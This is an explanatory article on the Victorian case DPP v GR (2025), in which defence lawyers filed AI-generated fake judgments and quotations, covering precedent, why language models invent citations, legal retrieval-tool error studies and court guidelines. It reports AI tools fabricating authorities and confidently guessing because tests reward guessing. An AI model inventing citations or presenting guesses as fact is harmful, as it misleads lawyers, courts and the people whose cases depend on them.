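# The false AI-generated citations filed in a Victorian murder case, DPP v GR (2025)

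## The murder case, the lawyers and what a citation is for

In August 2025 the lawyers for a teenage boy charged with murder in Melbourne, Australia, apologised to the Supreme Court of Victoria for their written submissions, the document setting out their argument. It contained invented quotations and cited court judgments that do not exist, all generated by an AI system. The prosecution had agreed to the document without checking its sources, and the errors were found only when the judge's staff tried to look up the judgments. The defence then sent a corrected version, but it cited legislation that does not exist.

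On Wednesday 13 August the boy's senior barrister, Rishi Nathwani KC, told Justice James Elliott that the defence team was "deeply sorry and embarrassed", according to CBS News' *Lawyer apologizes for fake quotes, fabricated judgments generated by AI*. Elliott had hoped to finish the case that day but had to continue on Thursday 14 August, when he found the boy not guilty of murder because of mental impairment. His judgment, *Director of Public Prosecutions v GR* [2025] VSC 490, also records what the lawyers had done.

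The false sources concerned where a court may hold a very unwell child whom it has just found not guilty. The verdict did not depend on them, since prosecution and defence already agreed on it.

### The killing and the verdict

GR is the judgment's name for the boy, whom the media may not identify because he is a child. The case arose from a fatal attack on a 41-year-old woman in Abbotsford, an inner suburb of Melbourne, on 5 April 2023. GR was 14 at the time, according to the judgment summary in the Children's Court of Victoria's *Criminal Division*, a research paper on criminal procedure for children. He was 16 by the time of the judgment, Woods reported for the news agency AAP in *Judge sprays lawyers for filing error-riddled AI papers*.

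The same research paper describes GR as the killer, but court reporters give a different account that fits the prosecution's case. Woods reported that the charge against GR rested on complicity, meaning the prosecution accused him of agreeing with a co-accused to commit the murder. Someone who joins such an agreement can be guilty of murder without attacking the victim. Cosoleto, who covered the co-accused's case for AAP, reported that the co-accused, then 15, carried out the attack.

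The alleged plan was to take the woman's car, drive to the Grampians mountain range in western Victoria, blow up a bridge and raise an anti-communist army to take over Australia. The co-accused took the car but abandoned it in Melbourne, Cosoleto reported. The rest of the plan was not carried out, and police arrested GR near Ballarat. GR had untreated schizophrenia and believed that he was a prophet of God.

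Two forensic psychiatrists, who assess people for the courts, reported on GR, and based on their reports the prosecution and the defence agreed that he had the defence of mental impairment. This defence comes from Victoria's Crimes (Mental Impairment and Unfitness to be Tried) Act 1997. It concerns the accused's state of mind at the time of the offence, while unfitness to be tried concerns their state of mind at the time of the trial. The law presumes that everyone is free of mental impairment, so the side that raises the defence has to show that it is more likely than not. The defence can succeed if a mental impairment left the accused unable to know either the nature and quality of the conduct or that it was wrong.

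GR's case came under the second. Elliott was satisfied that the boy could not "reason with a moderate degree of sense and composure" about whether reasonable people would see his conduct as wrong. The parties' agreement shortened the hearing, but the judge still had to be persuaded by the evidence.

The defence rests on the old principle that the law should not hold people responsible, or punish them, for something they did when a mental impairment had taken away their capacity to commit the offence. The Victorian Law Reform Commission sets out this principle in *The CMIA*, a background chapter on the Act. After an ordinary acquittal the person goes free, but after this verdict the court can either release the person unconditionally or declare them "liable to supervision", which leads to a supervision order. The order can let the person live in the community under conditions or place them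 in custody. Victoria's Court of Appeal has described a supervision order as treatment and "not a sentence or punishment".

So the judge has to decide where the person is placed. In the co-accused's case, Elliott announced an ordinary sentence of 15 years with no parole for the first 10. Cosoleto reported that Elliott then adjourned so that the Adult Parole Board could decide whether the youth should stay in youth detention. GR had no sentence to serve. Elliott declared him liable to supervision, but needed a report on him and a certificate stating which services were available before making a supervision order. The next hearing was set for 5 November, and GR had to be placed somewhere until then.

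The statute had a gap here. In 2014 the Victorian Parliament added rules for children with a mental impairment, but it wrote them for cases in the Children's Court, and GR's was in the Supreme Court. The provision that did apply to him, section 24(1), lists what a court may do with a person before making a supervision order. It does not expressly mention sending a child to a youth justice centre, where Victoria holds young people in custody. Elliott's staff pointed this out to the parties in an email of 30 July 2025, which *Bipartisan Submissions in a Criminal Trial Infected with Hallucinating AI* (Meredith, 2025) reprints as part of the judgment. The judge asked for an outline of argument on the extent of his power, to be filed jointly if the two sides could agree. The response to that request contained the AI-generated material.

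### Who does what

Lawyers in Victoria work as solicitors or as barristers. Solicitors deal with the client, prepare the case, file documents with the court and instruct the barristers, or counsel, who advise on the law and argue in the courtroom. GR's defence had a firm of solicitors and two barristers, a junior and a senior. The senior barrister, Nathwani, is a King's Counsel (KC). Australians also call KCs senior counsel or "silks", after their gowns. A junior is any barrister without that title, including some with decades of practice.

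The opposing party was the Director of Public Prosecutions, who prosecutes serious crime on behalf of the state. The Director is usually represented by barristers and solicitors rather than appearing in person, but the Director's title goes first in the name of the case. The cover page of the Supreme Court of Victoria's *DPP v PM* (2023), the trial of another child for murder, lists the Director as "Crown" and the child as "Accused".

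The judge has a small legal staff, called associates, whose tasks include looking up the authorities that the parties cite. An authority is any judgment, statute or other legal source that supports a point of law.

Every lawyer in a case owes a duty to the court as well as to their own side, and the duty to the court comes first if the two conflict. Lawyers call this the duty of candour. The Children's Court of Victoria quotes the usual statement of it, from Lord Reid in *Rondel v Worsley*, an English case of the 1960s. Reid said a barrister must fearlessly raise every point that may help the client, but has "an overriding duty to the court" and must not mislead it. The duty can hurt the client, because it forbids a barrister to hold back a judgment that helps the other side if the law or professional standards require its disclosure. Prosecutors have a heavier duty, because Rule 83 of the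 barristers' conduct rules requires them to help the court reach the truth and to give it "adequate submissions of law".

Judges need this because they work largely from the law that the parties put in front of them. In most cases there is a second safeguard, because each side has every reason to look for faults in the other's authorities. Joint submissions remove that safeguard. The prosecution and defence wanted the same outcome on where GR should go, so neither had anything to gain from finding a fault in the document. The only remaining safeguards were the lawyers' own sense of duty and the associates' habit of looking up citations.

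### What a citation is for

Australian courts decide new cases partly by looking at what courts have decided before, a system called precedent. A higher court's decisions bind the courts below it. Decisions by other judges of the same court are not strictly binding, but judges usually follow them unless they think them plainly wrong, so that the law applied to a case does not depend on which judge hears it.

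In *R v Sebalj* (2003), a Supreme Court judge had to decide what "mental impairment" meant in the 1997 Act. He held that Parliament had not changed the old law, under which the defence of insanity required a "disease of the mind". Like the High Court of Australia in *R v Falconer* (1990), he treated that phrase as another term for mental illness. In 2005, another judge held in *R v Martin (No 1)* that a drug-induced psychosis without an accompanying mental illness falls outside the defence. A third judge adopted the reasoning of both decisions in 2007. A barrister relying on the defence today has to deal with these decisions, and does so by citing them.

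The invented judgments in GR's case were presented as decisions of the Supreme Court of Victoria. If they had gone undetected, Elliott would have mistaken them for rulings by his own colleagues on the power he was about to use.

A citation is the address at which anyone can find the decision and read it. The one for GR's case comes apart like this:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *Director of Public Prosecutions v GR* | The parties: the prosecutor, then the accused, here under initials because he is a child |
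| [2025] | The year of the judgment |
| VSC | The court: the Supreme Court of Victoria |
| 490 | The judgment's number in that court's series for the year |
| at [61] | An optional addition that points to a paragraph, here the one where Elliott turns to the use of AI |

Lawyers call a citation that uses the court's own numbering "medium neutral" because it works the same way on paper and on any website. Important decisions get a second citation when a publisher prints them in a series of law reports. For example, a 2023 ruling on what the prosecution must prove to establish complicity in murder is cited as [2023] VSCA 166 and also as 71 VR 361, which means volume 71 of the Victorian Reports, page 361. The Victorian Reports' *DPP v Gebregiorgis* (2025) gives both citations.

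The letters in the middle of a citation matter most because they identify the court, which shows how much weight the decision carries. One kidnapping prosecution went through three courts. The prosecution's written submissions to the High Court of Australia (2025) cite the County Court sentence as [2023] VCC 367 and the decision of the Court of Appeal, which sits above the County Court, as [2024] VSCA 324. The High Court, which sits above both, then allowed the prosecution's appeal in [2025] HCA 49. The Children's Court of Victoria keeps summaries of current law, and its *Amendments to Research Materials* (2026) lists the Court of Appeal summary as "substantially amended" because of the High Court's decision. A lawyer who cited the 2024 decision without checking for later ones would be citing a real judgment but could still get the law wrong.

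For that reason, a lawyer verifying a citation has to confirm that the case exists, read the decision, find the quoted words in it and make sure that it supports the point. The citation's format doesn't help with any of these checks. Changing 490 to 446 in the citation for GR's case leads to *DPP v Siner*, a different murder case from the same year, also with an agreed defence of mental impairment. A number higher than the court reached that year leads to no case, but the citation looks just as valid on the page.

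### Speeches and reports

When a statute is unclear and no earlier decision settles the point, a court looks for the statute's purpose. Victorian law lets judges consult material outside the statute to find that purpose. The submissions about GR used two kinds of this material and included invented quotations from both.

One was a second reading speech, in which the minister in charge of a bill explains its purpose to parliament. If section 24(1) is unclear about whether a judge may send a child to a youth justice centre, a sentence in that speech about children in custody could persuade the judge one way or the other.

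Ministers' speeches often don't explain the rule a court is considering. In *R v Fitchett* (2009), the Court of Appeal considered why the 1997 Act requires judges to tell juries what happens to an accused after a verdict of not guilty because of mental impairment. The Attorney-General had not explained the rule in his speech introducing the law, so the judges worked out a likely reason: jurors who knew nothing of supervision might refuse the verdict for fear of setting a dangerous person free. A fabricated quotation is harmful in such a case because it supplies the explanation the minister never gave, and the judge then has no reason to keep looking.

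The other was the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Review of the Crimes (Mental Impairment and Unfitness to be Tried) Act* (2014). The Commission is a public body that studies areas of law and recommends changes. The Attorney-General asked it to examine the 1997 Act in August 2012, according to the Commission's *Executive summary*. Such a report is not law, and a government can ignore it, but a court reads it to learn what was wrong with the statute and what the experts wanted done. This one also mattered to GR in practice because it had recommended a secure psychiatric unit for adolescents, and eleven years later Victoria still had none.

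The errors in these submissions are called hallucinations, which are plausible but false content produced by a language model. A language model is an AI system trained to predict text, and it is the basis of chatbots and many legal research tools. In legal work, hallucinations are usually fabricated authorities: cases, statutes or quotations that do not exist but are cited in the correct format, with names, a year, a court code and a number.

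## Why language models invent court cases

The court documents do not identify the AI system that produced the false judgments and quotations in GR's case, so we cannot tell from them why that particular system failed. Researchers understand the general mechanism much better. Language models produce false citations because of how they generate text, and the problem persists partly because of how developers train and grade the models.

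### How a model writes a citation

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its developer trains it by adjusting it on an enormous collection of text until it predicts well. When someone asks it a question, the model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This process doesn't include looking anything up unless the developer has connected the model to a search tool.

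A language model generates a citation piece by piece. Each piece fits the ones before it, but nothing in the process ensures that the name, year and number belong to the same judgment, or to any judgment. If a lawyer asks for a Victorian decision on sending a child to a youth justice centre, the citation will probably begin with "DPP v" or "R v", as the names of Victorian criminal cases usually do. A surname or a pair of initials comes next, and hundreds would fit. A year in square brackets follows, then "VSC", because those letters follow the year in thousands of Supreme Court citations. The citation ends with a number, and almost any number up to several hundred looks right.

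A language model can learn the form of a citation from every citation in its training text, but it can learn which number goes with a judgment's name only from texts that cite that judgment. For most judgments, there are few such texts. The model also can't deduce the number, because nothing about GR's case makes it 490 rather than 489.

Once the citation is in the text, the model continues from it. The model is then likely to describe what the court decided, and the description will tend to suit the lawyer's argument because that argument is in the text too. Models invent quotations in the same way. A model trained on many ministers' speeches can write a sentence that sounds like a minister's, whether or not any minister ever said it.

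Some false citations even lead to a real case. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". There is a judgment at that place in the US law reports, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

Models do very badly when they have to supply an exact citation from memory. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen and Yin, 2026) tested 21 models on roughly 24,000 items of this kind, and even the strongest scored below 7 out of 100 on finding or completing a citation. On the tasks that depended most on recall, 20 of the 21 models gave a specific but wrong or poorly matching authority more than 94% of the time. Ordinary drafting is easier because a model can cite the cases that appear most often in its training text, and error rates in drafting tests are much lower.

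### Obscure points of law

Language models make fewer errors about famous cases because their training text repeats the names, citations and results of those cases many times, in later judgments, textbooks, lecture notes and news reports. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested models on cases from the three levels of the US federal courts. The models made the fewest errors about the Supreme Court and the most about the district courts, where most litigants appear.

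Models' error rates on legal questions also vary by place. In *Place Matters* (2025), Curran, Sporne and colleagues took 100 everyday legal problems from an online advice forum and asked three leading models of late 2024 which law applied in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Two qualified lawyers compared each summary with the actual law and found errors in 45% of the answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Some errors were small, such as a reference to a neighbouring subsection. The rates for major errors alone were 24%, 37% and 46%.

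The accuracy of the Sydney answers also differed between national and state law. Of the answers that relied on the national Fair Work Act, 39% contained errors. The models cited the New South Wales tenancy statute 32 times and never got it fully right. Curran and colleagues suspect that larger jurisdictions produce more text for a model to learn from (California has 39 million people and New South Wales has 8 million), but they didn't test that explanation. Only 0.5% of answers named a law that did not exist. In most of the errors, the statute was real but the section or the summary was wrong.

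The question in GR's case was how one section of a Victorian statute applied to a child, which is narrower than any of these. The training text of whatever tool the lawyers used can't have contained much discussion of it.

### Why models guess

None of this explains why a model doesn't say "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers the best-known explanation. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech.

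Their argument starts by comparing two tasks: writing a true statement, and recognising whether a given statement is true. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random falsehoods. A model can sort this pile, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and anything above a certain cut-off can count as "true". If the model sorts badly, it is giving some falsehoods the kind of probability that true statements get, and sooner or later it will write them. Kalai and colleagues prove that, after the first stage of training,

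share of false statements written ≥ 2 × share sorted wrongly − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements and E the number of possible false ones. V/E is tiny for something like a birthday, where one date is right and 364 are wrong. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the training text, and ordinary training keeps it small. When both terms are small, a model that missorts 10% of the pile will write falsehoods at least about 20% of the time.

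The proof covers any model that a developer fits to a body of text, not only models trained to predict the next word. The result holds even if every statement in the training text is true. Real training text contains errors, which can only make the problem worse.

Sorting true statements from false ones is hardest when the facts follow no pattern. Birthdays, unlike spelling, have no rules that a model can learn. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

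The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who found a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's notebook are of species seen only once, then about a fifth of future sightings will be of species not yet in the notebook. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in a model's training data indicates how many others are missing from it. Citation numbers seem to be the kind of fact that appears only once. A single judge's ruling on a procedural point might appear in one text or none, whereas *R v Falconer*, the High Court's decision on insanity, must appear in a great many.

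The theorem does not make false answers inevitable in a finished product. A system that answered only from a fixed list of known facts, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never invent anything. After the first stage of training, developers refine a model to make it more useful and accurate, and they could teach it to decline to answer when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way models are tested discourages this. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On those tests, a model that always guesses will beat an equally capable model that admits uncertainty, and developers compete on the scores.

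"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper mistakenly gives 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) A guess with a 50% chance of being right then scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, so abstaining scores better. Without the penalty, the same guess would average +0.5.

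| Chance that the answer is right | Average score if errors cost nothing | Average score if an error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.5 | −1 |
| 75% | +0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but the claim that new scoring rules would change how models behave is a prediction that depends on the whole industry adopting them.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) measured the same tendency in law. Demir took passages from US judgments that cite an earlier case and describe its holding (what that case decided), blanked out the description, and asked models to choose the right one from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, the right holding was missing and the correct choice was "none of these". Six text-writing models still picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best and GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of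 the six, did worst, but Claude Haiku 5.5, a 2026 model, was also wrong in 81% of them.

These were mostly small, cheap models at low reasoning settings, so larger ones may do better. Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, chose a wrong holding in only 30% of the items with no right answer, but it also rejected the right holding in 26% of the items that had one. Demir got a better result by accepting Gemini's answer only when another model agreed with it. This cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of all items, but left more items for a person to check.

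### Looking documents up first

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the tool looks up documents before it answers. It converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares this list with similar lists for the passages in a database, and fetches the closest matches. A language model then receives those passages along with the question and writes an answer from them, so it relies less on what it learned in training.

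Retrieval should make wholly invented cases much rarer, because it gives the model real ones to work from. It still allows many other errors, as Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) found in *Hallucination-Free?* when they tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant US legal publishers.

The search can fetch the wrong document. Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude" when asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal cases. The terms sound similar but are unrelated. When asked for notable opinions by a judge who never existed, it offered a real opinion by another judge. The document can also be out of date, so a tool may present a rule as current after a higher court has overturned it.

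A model can also misread the right document. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters product, stated the opposite of what the US Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States*. In another answer, it attributed a promise to a court that had only described a company's promise to its users. Such errors are easy to make with judgments, because a judge normally sets out both sides' arguments before rejecting one.

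Retrieval doesn't prevent false quotations either. The model still writes its answer a fragment at a time, and the words can differ from the source. The Westlaw tool attributed a statement about deadlines to a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules, but the rules contain no such paragraph.

Legal databases sometimes contain fake cases too. In June 2023 a New York judge penalised lawyers for citing fake cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, and attached one of the fakes to his decision as an example. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both added the fake case's full text and linked the citations in it, which led to other fake cases. They removed the text within days.

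Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions to test the tools and registered them publicly beforehand. The questions ranged from bar exam problems to recent changes in the law, and some contained a deliberate mistake. Legal experts marked the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. Lexis+ AI was at the low end and answered 65% of questions accurately, the most of the three tools. Westlaw's tool was at the high end. Ask Practical Law AI had a rate near the low end, but it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions.

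LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was defensible only in that the links led to real documents. But Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, so the error rates they found don't estimate how often a lawyer would meet an error in daily work.

The figures are also dated. The study was published in 2025, but its tests ran from March to May 2024. They did not cover LexisNexis's Protégé, from January 2025, or the version of Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel released in August 2025, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*. Newer products haven't ended the problem, though. BeSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel.

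### How far the problem has shrunk

Invented citations have become much rarer since the first version of ChatGPT, though not steadily. Tests of retrieval tools do not provide a comparable record over time, because each uses different questions and a different definition of error. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, describes the existing studies as snapshots of particular tools doing particular tasks.

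Liu and colleagues come closest to measuring a trend. They gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models, each at one time the default for free users, and checked the more than 8,000 resulting citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. About 25% of citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

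Even a low rate adds up over a whole document. If each citation had the same independent chance of being false, a document with ten citations would contain at least one false one this often:

| Model | False citations | Chance of at least one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 94% |
| Best GPT-4o (2024) | 1.23% | 12% |
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | 6.57% | 49% |

Errors probably cluster in documents on obscure subjects, so the true chances will differ. Newer models also put more citations in each document and cite lesser-known cases, which are harder to check. The series ends in late 2025, so it does not cover the stronger models of 2026.

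One of the retrieval tests is unusually close to GR's case because it covers Victorian criminal law. For *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) wrote 100 difficult questions from the Criminal Charge Book, a manual Victorian judges use to instruct juries. They combined three search models with two language models and counted an answer as a hallucination if the fetched passages did not support it, even if it was correct. The hallucination rate averaged 5.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11.3% for GPT-5.2.

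How often GPT-5.2 gave unsupported answers depended heavily on the search model. The rate was 3% with the best search model, which found the right passage for 86% of the questions, and 18% with the worst. One reason for caution is that the researchers' company, Isaacus, sells the best search model. Another is that GPT-5.2 marked the answers, including its own, although the researchers' own check found the marking 99% accurate.

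Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, found a wider spread when they evaluated eight retrieval systems on 317 questions about European data protection law and a French-language civil code. The share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim ranged from 8% to 48%. A small open model from 2024 had the highest rates. The best system used GPT-5, and only 1.5% of its claims on data protection were unsupported or contradicted. But those answers contained about 18 claims each, so one in five still had at least one such claim.

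Das and colleagues also tried 142 questions written by legal experts, and the answers to those with a false premise were poor. Lawyers can easily ask such a question by accident, because a request for cases that support an argument assumes that some exist.

Human lawyers make mistakes too. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared four AI products, including ChatGPT, with a group of lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. An answer counted as accurate only if it was correct and contained nothing wrong. The AI products averaged 80% and the lawyers 71%, according to Vals AI's *Alexi* (2025), the results page for one of the products. The test didn't include the market leaders, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted. The score also covers every kind of mistake, so a tool can be more accurate than lawyers on average and still make up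 cases, which lawyers rarely did before they had AI.

AI can also help find such errors. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 search tools and tested it on 1,300 excerpts. Some came from real briefs in which they had planted false citations, and the rest were holdings written by language models. GPT-5 caught 84% of the false citations but also raised many false alarms. It reliably spotted cases that did not exist but found only 53% of the wrong page references. Wholly invented cases, like those in the GR submissions, are among the easiest errors to catch because a search for them finds nothing.

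## What lawyers had been told before August 2025

Courts had been warning lawyers about AI-generated citations for two years by July 2025, when GR's lawyers needed an outline of argument. The Supreme Court of Victoria had published its own guidelines more than a year earlier, but fewer than a third of the lawyers surveyed by the state's regulator in early 2025 had read them.

### Warnings from New York and London

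The best-known warning was *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in the Southern District of New York. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart hit his knee during a flight, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. To respond, one of his lawyers, who had practised only in state courts, had to research an international air treaty and federal bankruptcy law. He used ChatGPT, which made up judgments that helped his client. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's decision, a colleague then signed the document citing them under penalty of perjury and filed it without reading any of the cases.

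Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find most of the cases. The lawyer who had done the research couldn't find one of them either. He assumed it was unpublished or hard to get, and testified that he "just never thought it could be made up". When Castel ordered copies of the judgments, the two lawyers filed excerpts from the invented ones. They began to tell the truth only in late May, ten weeks after Avianca's objection.

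Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, because they had consciously avoided the truth and made false statements to him. One had sought more time by falsely claiming to be on vacation. Castel did not object to lawyers using a reliable AI tool. He wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had owned up early. The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 between them and write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

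Later in 2023, lawyers for Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former personal lawyer, cited more invented rulings. Cohen took the blame and said he hadn't realised the Google tool he used for research could make things up, CBS News reported.

The English High Court gave a sterner warning on 6 June 2025, less than eight weeks before Elliott's staff emailed the parties in GR's case. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a panel of the court known as the Divisional Court heard two cases because judges suspected or knew that lawyers had used AI without checking what it wrote. Dame Victoria Sharp explained that the panel heard them under its power to enforce the duties that lawyers owe to the court.

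In the *Ayinde* case, a junior barrister denied using AI, and Sharp rejected her account. According to *Fake it ‘til you… get referred to the SRA*, an article on the ruling by the law firm Hausfeld, Sharp saw two possibilities. Either the barrister had deliberately included fake citations, which would clearly be contempt of court, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue.

Sharp warned that lawyers who present false material as genuine may be in contempt of court. In the "most egregious cases", CBS News reported, they may be guilty of perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison.

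English professional bodies had published guidance on AI before the two cases occurred, and the judges concluded that guidance alone was not enough. They sent the judgment to the bodies that represent barristers and solicitors and asked them to consider urgently what else to do, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Senior judges fire warning over misuse of AI before courts*. In future hearings of this kind, the court would ask whether the profession's leaders had made sure that lawyers understood their duties.

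*Ayinde* is an English ruling, so it doesn't bind Victorian courts. But a Melbourne barrister could hardly treat it as irrelevant, because the usual statement of a Victorian barrister's duty to the court also comes from an English judgment, *Rondel v Worsley*.

### The Victorian guidelines

Victorian lawyers could also learn of the risk from their own courts. In May 2024, the Supreme Court of Victoria published its five-page *Guidelines for Litigants* on using AI in litigation. The County Court adopted them that July.

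Under the guidelines, lawyers who use AI tools should understand how the tools work and their limits. They must not let the use of AI mislead the court or the other side about what work they have done or what the program produced. The parties should ordinarily tell each other how they used AI for a legal task. They should also tell the court where it matters, for example if the judge needs to know where a document came from to decide how much weight to give it. Telling the other side is especially important with joint submissions, because the other side has to decide whether to put its name to the document.

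The court also told lawyers to check AI-generated text for mistakes, noting that people had already suffered from relying on "made-up cases", the kind of error that later turned up in GR's case. The text might also be out of date, leave out arguments, or be based on the law of another jurisdiction. Whoever signs or files a document remains responsible for its accuracy, and the court thought blaming an AI tool was unlikely to be an adequate response.

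The guidelines were less clear about how to check. The court never told lawyers to look up every citation in a legal database, which is the obvious way to check. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Court user guidelines to support safe use of AI*, a chapter of its report on AI in the courts, identifies two other weaknesses. The guidelines are not enforceable, and they don't state whether they cover criminal cases.

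The court had addressed the guidelines to everyone conducting litigation before it and had tied the use of AI to the duty of candour, which applies in every case. A criminal barrister might have taken them to be about civil litigation, partly because the only statute they name is the Civil Procedure Act, but that would have been a poor excuse. In GR's case, Elliott treated it as essential that all lawyers follow the guidelines.

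The Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner (VLSB+C), which regulates lawyers in the state, had also set out what it expected of lawyers using AI in June 2024. That December, it published a joint statement with its counterparts in New South Wales and Western Australia, under which lawyers must verify that AI output is accurate and relevant. The insurer that covers Victorian lawyers for negligence had published advice on the risks. In 2024, a judge in a case called *Dayal* referred a Victorian solicitor to the regulator over AI-generated citations.

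The Victorian Bar, the state's association of barristers, did not release its guidance on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) until August 2025, the month of GR's hearing. Barristers in New South Wales had received theirs in July 2023.

### What has dated in the guidelines

The court's description of the technology is now less reliable than its advice. The court wrote that language models are not "a legal research tool". That was doubtful even in May 2024, when Magesh and colleagues were testing legal research tools built on language models. The statement is still a useful warning against asking a chatbot to recall cases from memory.

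The court also wrote that the output of a language model "is not the product of reasoning". Since late 2024 developers have trained models to work through a problem in steps before answering, so that description no longer fits the leading models well. Caution is still warranted, because a model can reason soundly about a point of law and still attach the wrong number to a case. The warning that a model may lack information about recent judgments is also partly out of date, since many tools now search for current documents.

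The court hedged its remark that specialised legal tools "appear more likely" to be reliable than general ones, but a busy lawyer could still read it as reassurance. The specialised tools that Magesh and colleagues tested often hallucinated on hard questions. The regulator, VLSB+C, was more wary in its *Submission to the Victorian Law Reform Commission*. It saw a significant risk that nobody was adequately explaining the limits of AI products to lawyers, including products sold as specialised legal tools. Lawyers are badly placed to judge sellers' claims about such technology, and those who believe an optimistic claim may rely on the product too much.

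### The stricter rule in New South Wales

The Supreme Court of neighbouring New South Wales issued Practice Note SC Gen 23 on 21 November 2024, to take effect on 3 February 2025. A practice note is a court's published instructions on how to conduct cases before it. The text of SC Gen 23 is in the Supreme Court's *Generative AI Practice Note and Judicial Guidelines* (2024).

The note lets lawyers use generative AI to prepare written submissions if the author states in the submissions that all citations and references to the evidence exist, are accurate and are relevant to the case. In the version first issued, lawyers could not use generative AI to verify this. A week before the rule took effect, the Supreme Court of New South Wales announced in its *AI Practice Note* (2025) that it had softened the ban by adding the word "solely". Lawyers now must not rely solely on such a tool, so they may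 use AI to help find errors as long as they also check by other means.

The court was stricter about evidence. Lawyers must not use generative AI to write the content of a witness statement, and each statement must include a disclosure that it wasn't used that way. The first version of the note also banned lawyers from entering certain restricted information into any generative AI program, including anything a statute forbids people to publish. The amended note allows this if the program keeps the information confidential and doesn't use it for training.

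The two states compare like this on written submissions:

| | Victoria, May 2024 | New South Wales, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Guidelines | Practice note |
| Checking citations | Lawyers should check AI text for errors | The author must state in the document that citations exist, are accurate and are relevant |
| Checking with AI | Not mentioned | Allowed, but not as the only check |
| Telling the other side about AI | Ordinarily expected | Follows from the statement in the document |

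The New South Wales rule also has a gap. The author has to make the statement only if someone used generative AI, and the note's definition is unclear about legal research tools. It lists products such as Westlaw Precision and CoCounsel as examples of generative AI, but it exempts "dedicated legal research software" that uses AI to search judgments and statutes. Many products search and then write an answer. The sensible reading is that only the search is exempt, but a lawyer in a hurry could easily decide that the rule doesn't apply.

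A signed statement also doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the citations. The lawyer who filed the fake cases in *Mata* had declared under penalty of perjury that the contents were true, but he had read none of the cases. A statement specifically about citations might have made him check them, because a declaration that covers the whole document, as his did, is easier to sign without thinking about any one part.

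New South Wales also gave its judges guidelines, which list "red flags" for AI-written submissions. These include inaccurate or non-existent citations, repetitive, unspecific language, and spelling from another country. Judges may ask lawyers whether they used AI and how they verified the result.

None of this applied in Victoria, but a Melbourne barrister who had read the note would have known that the neighbouring state's Supreme Court expected lawyers to confirm that every citation in an AI-assisted document existed.

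### How many lawyers had read the guidelines

The best evidence on what Victorian lawyers knew is a survey that the VLSB+C calls a census. All 29,537 holders of a practising certificate were invited, and 1,887 (6.4%) responded. The survey ran from 20 February to 27 March 2025, according to the Legal Services Research Centre's *The 2025 Victorian Lawyer Census Technical Report* (2026). The centre, the regulator's research arm, weighted the answers by age, gender and type of certificate to match the whole profession.

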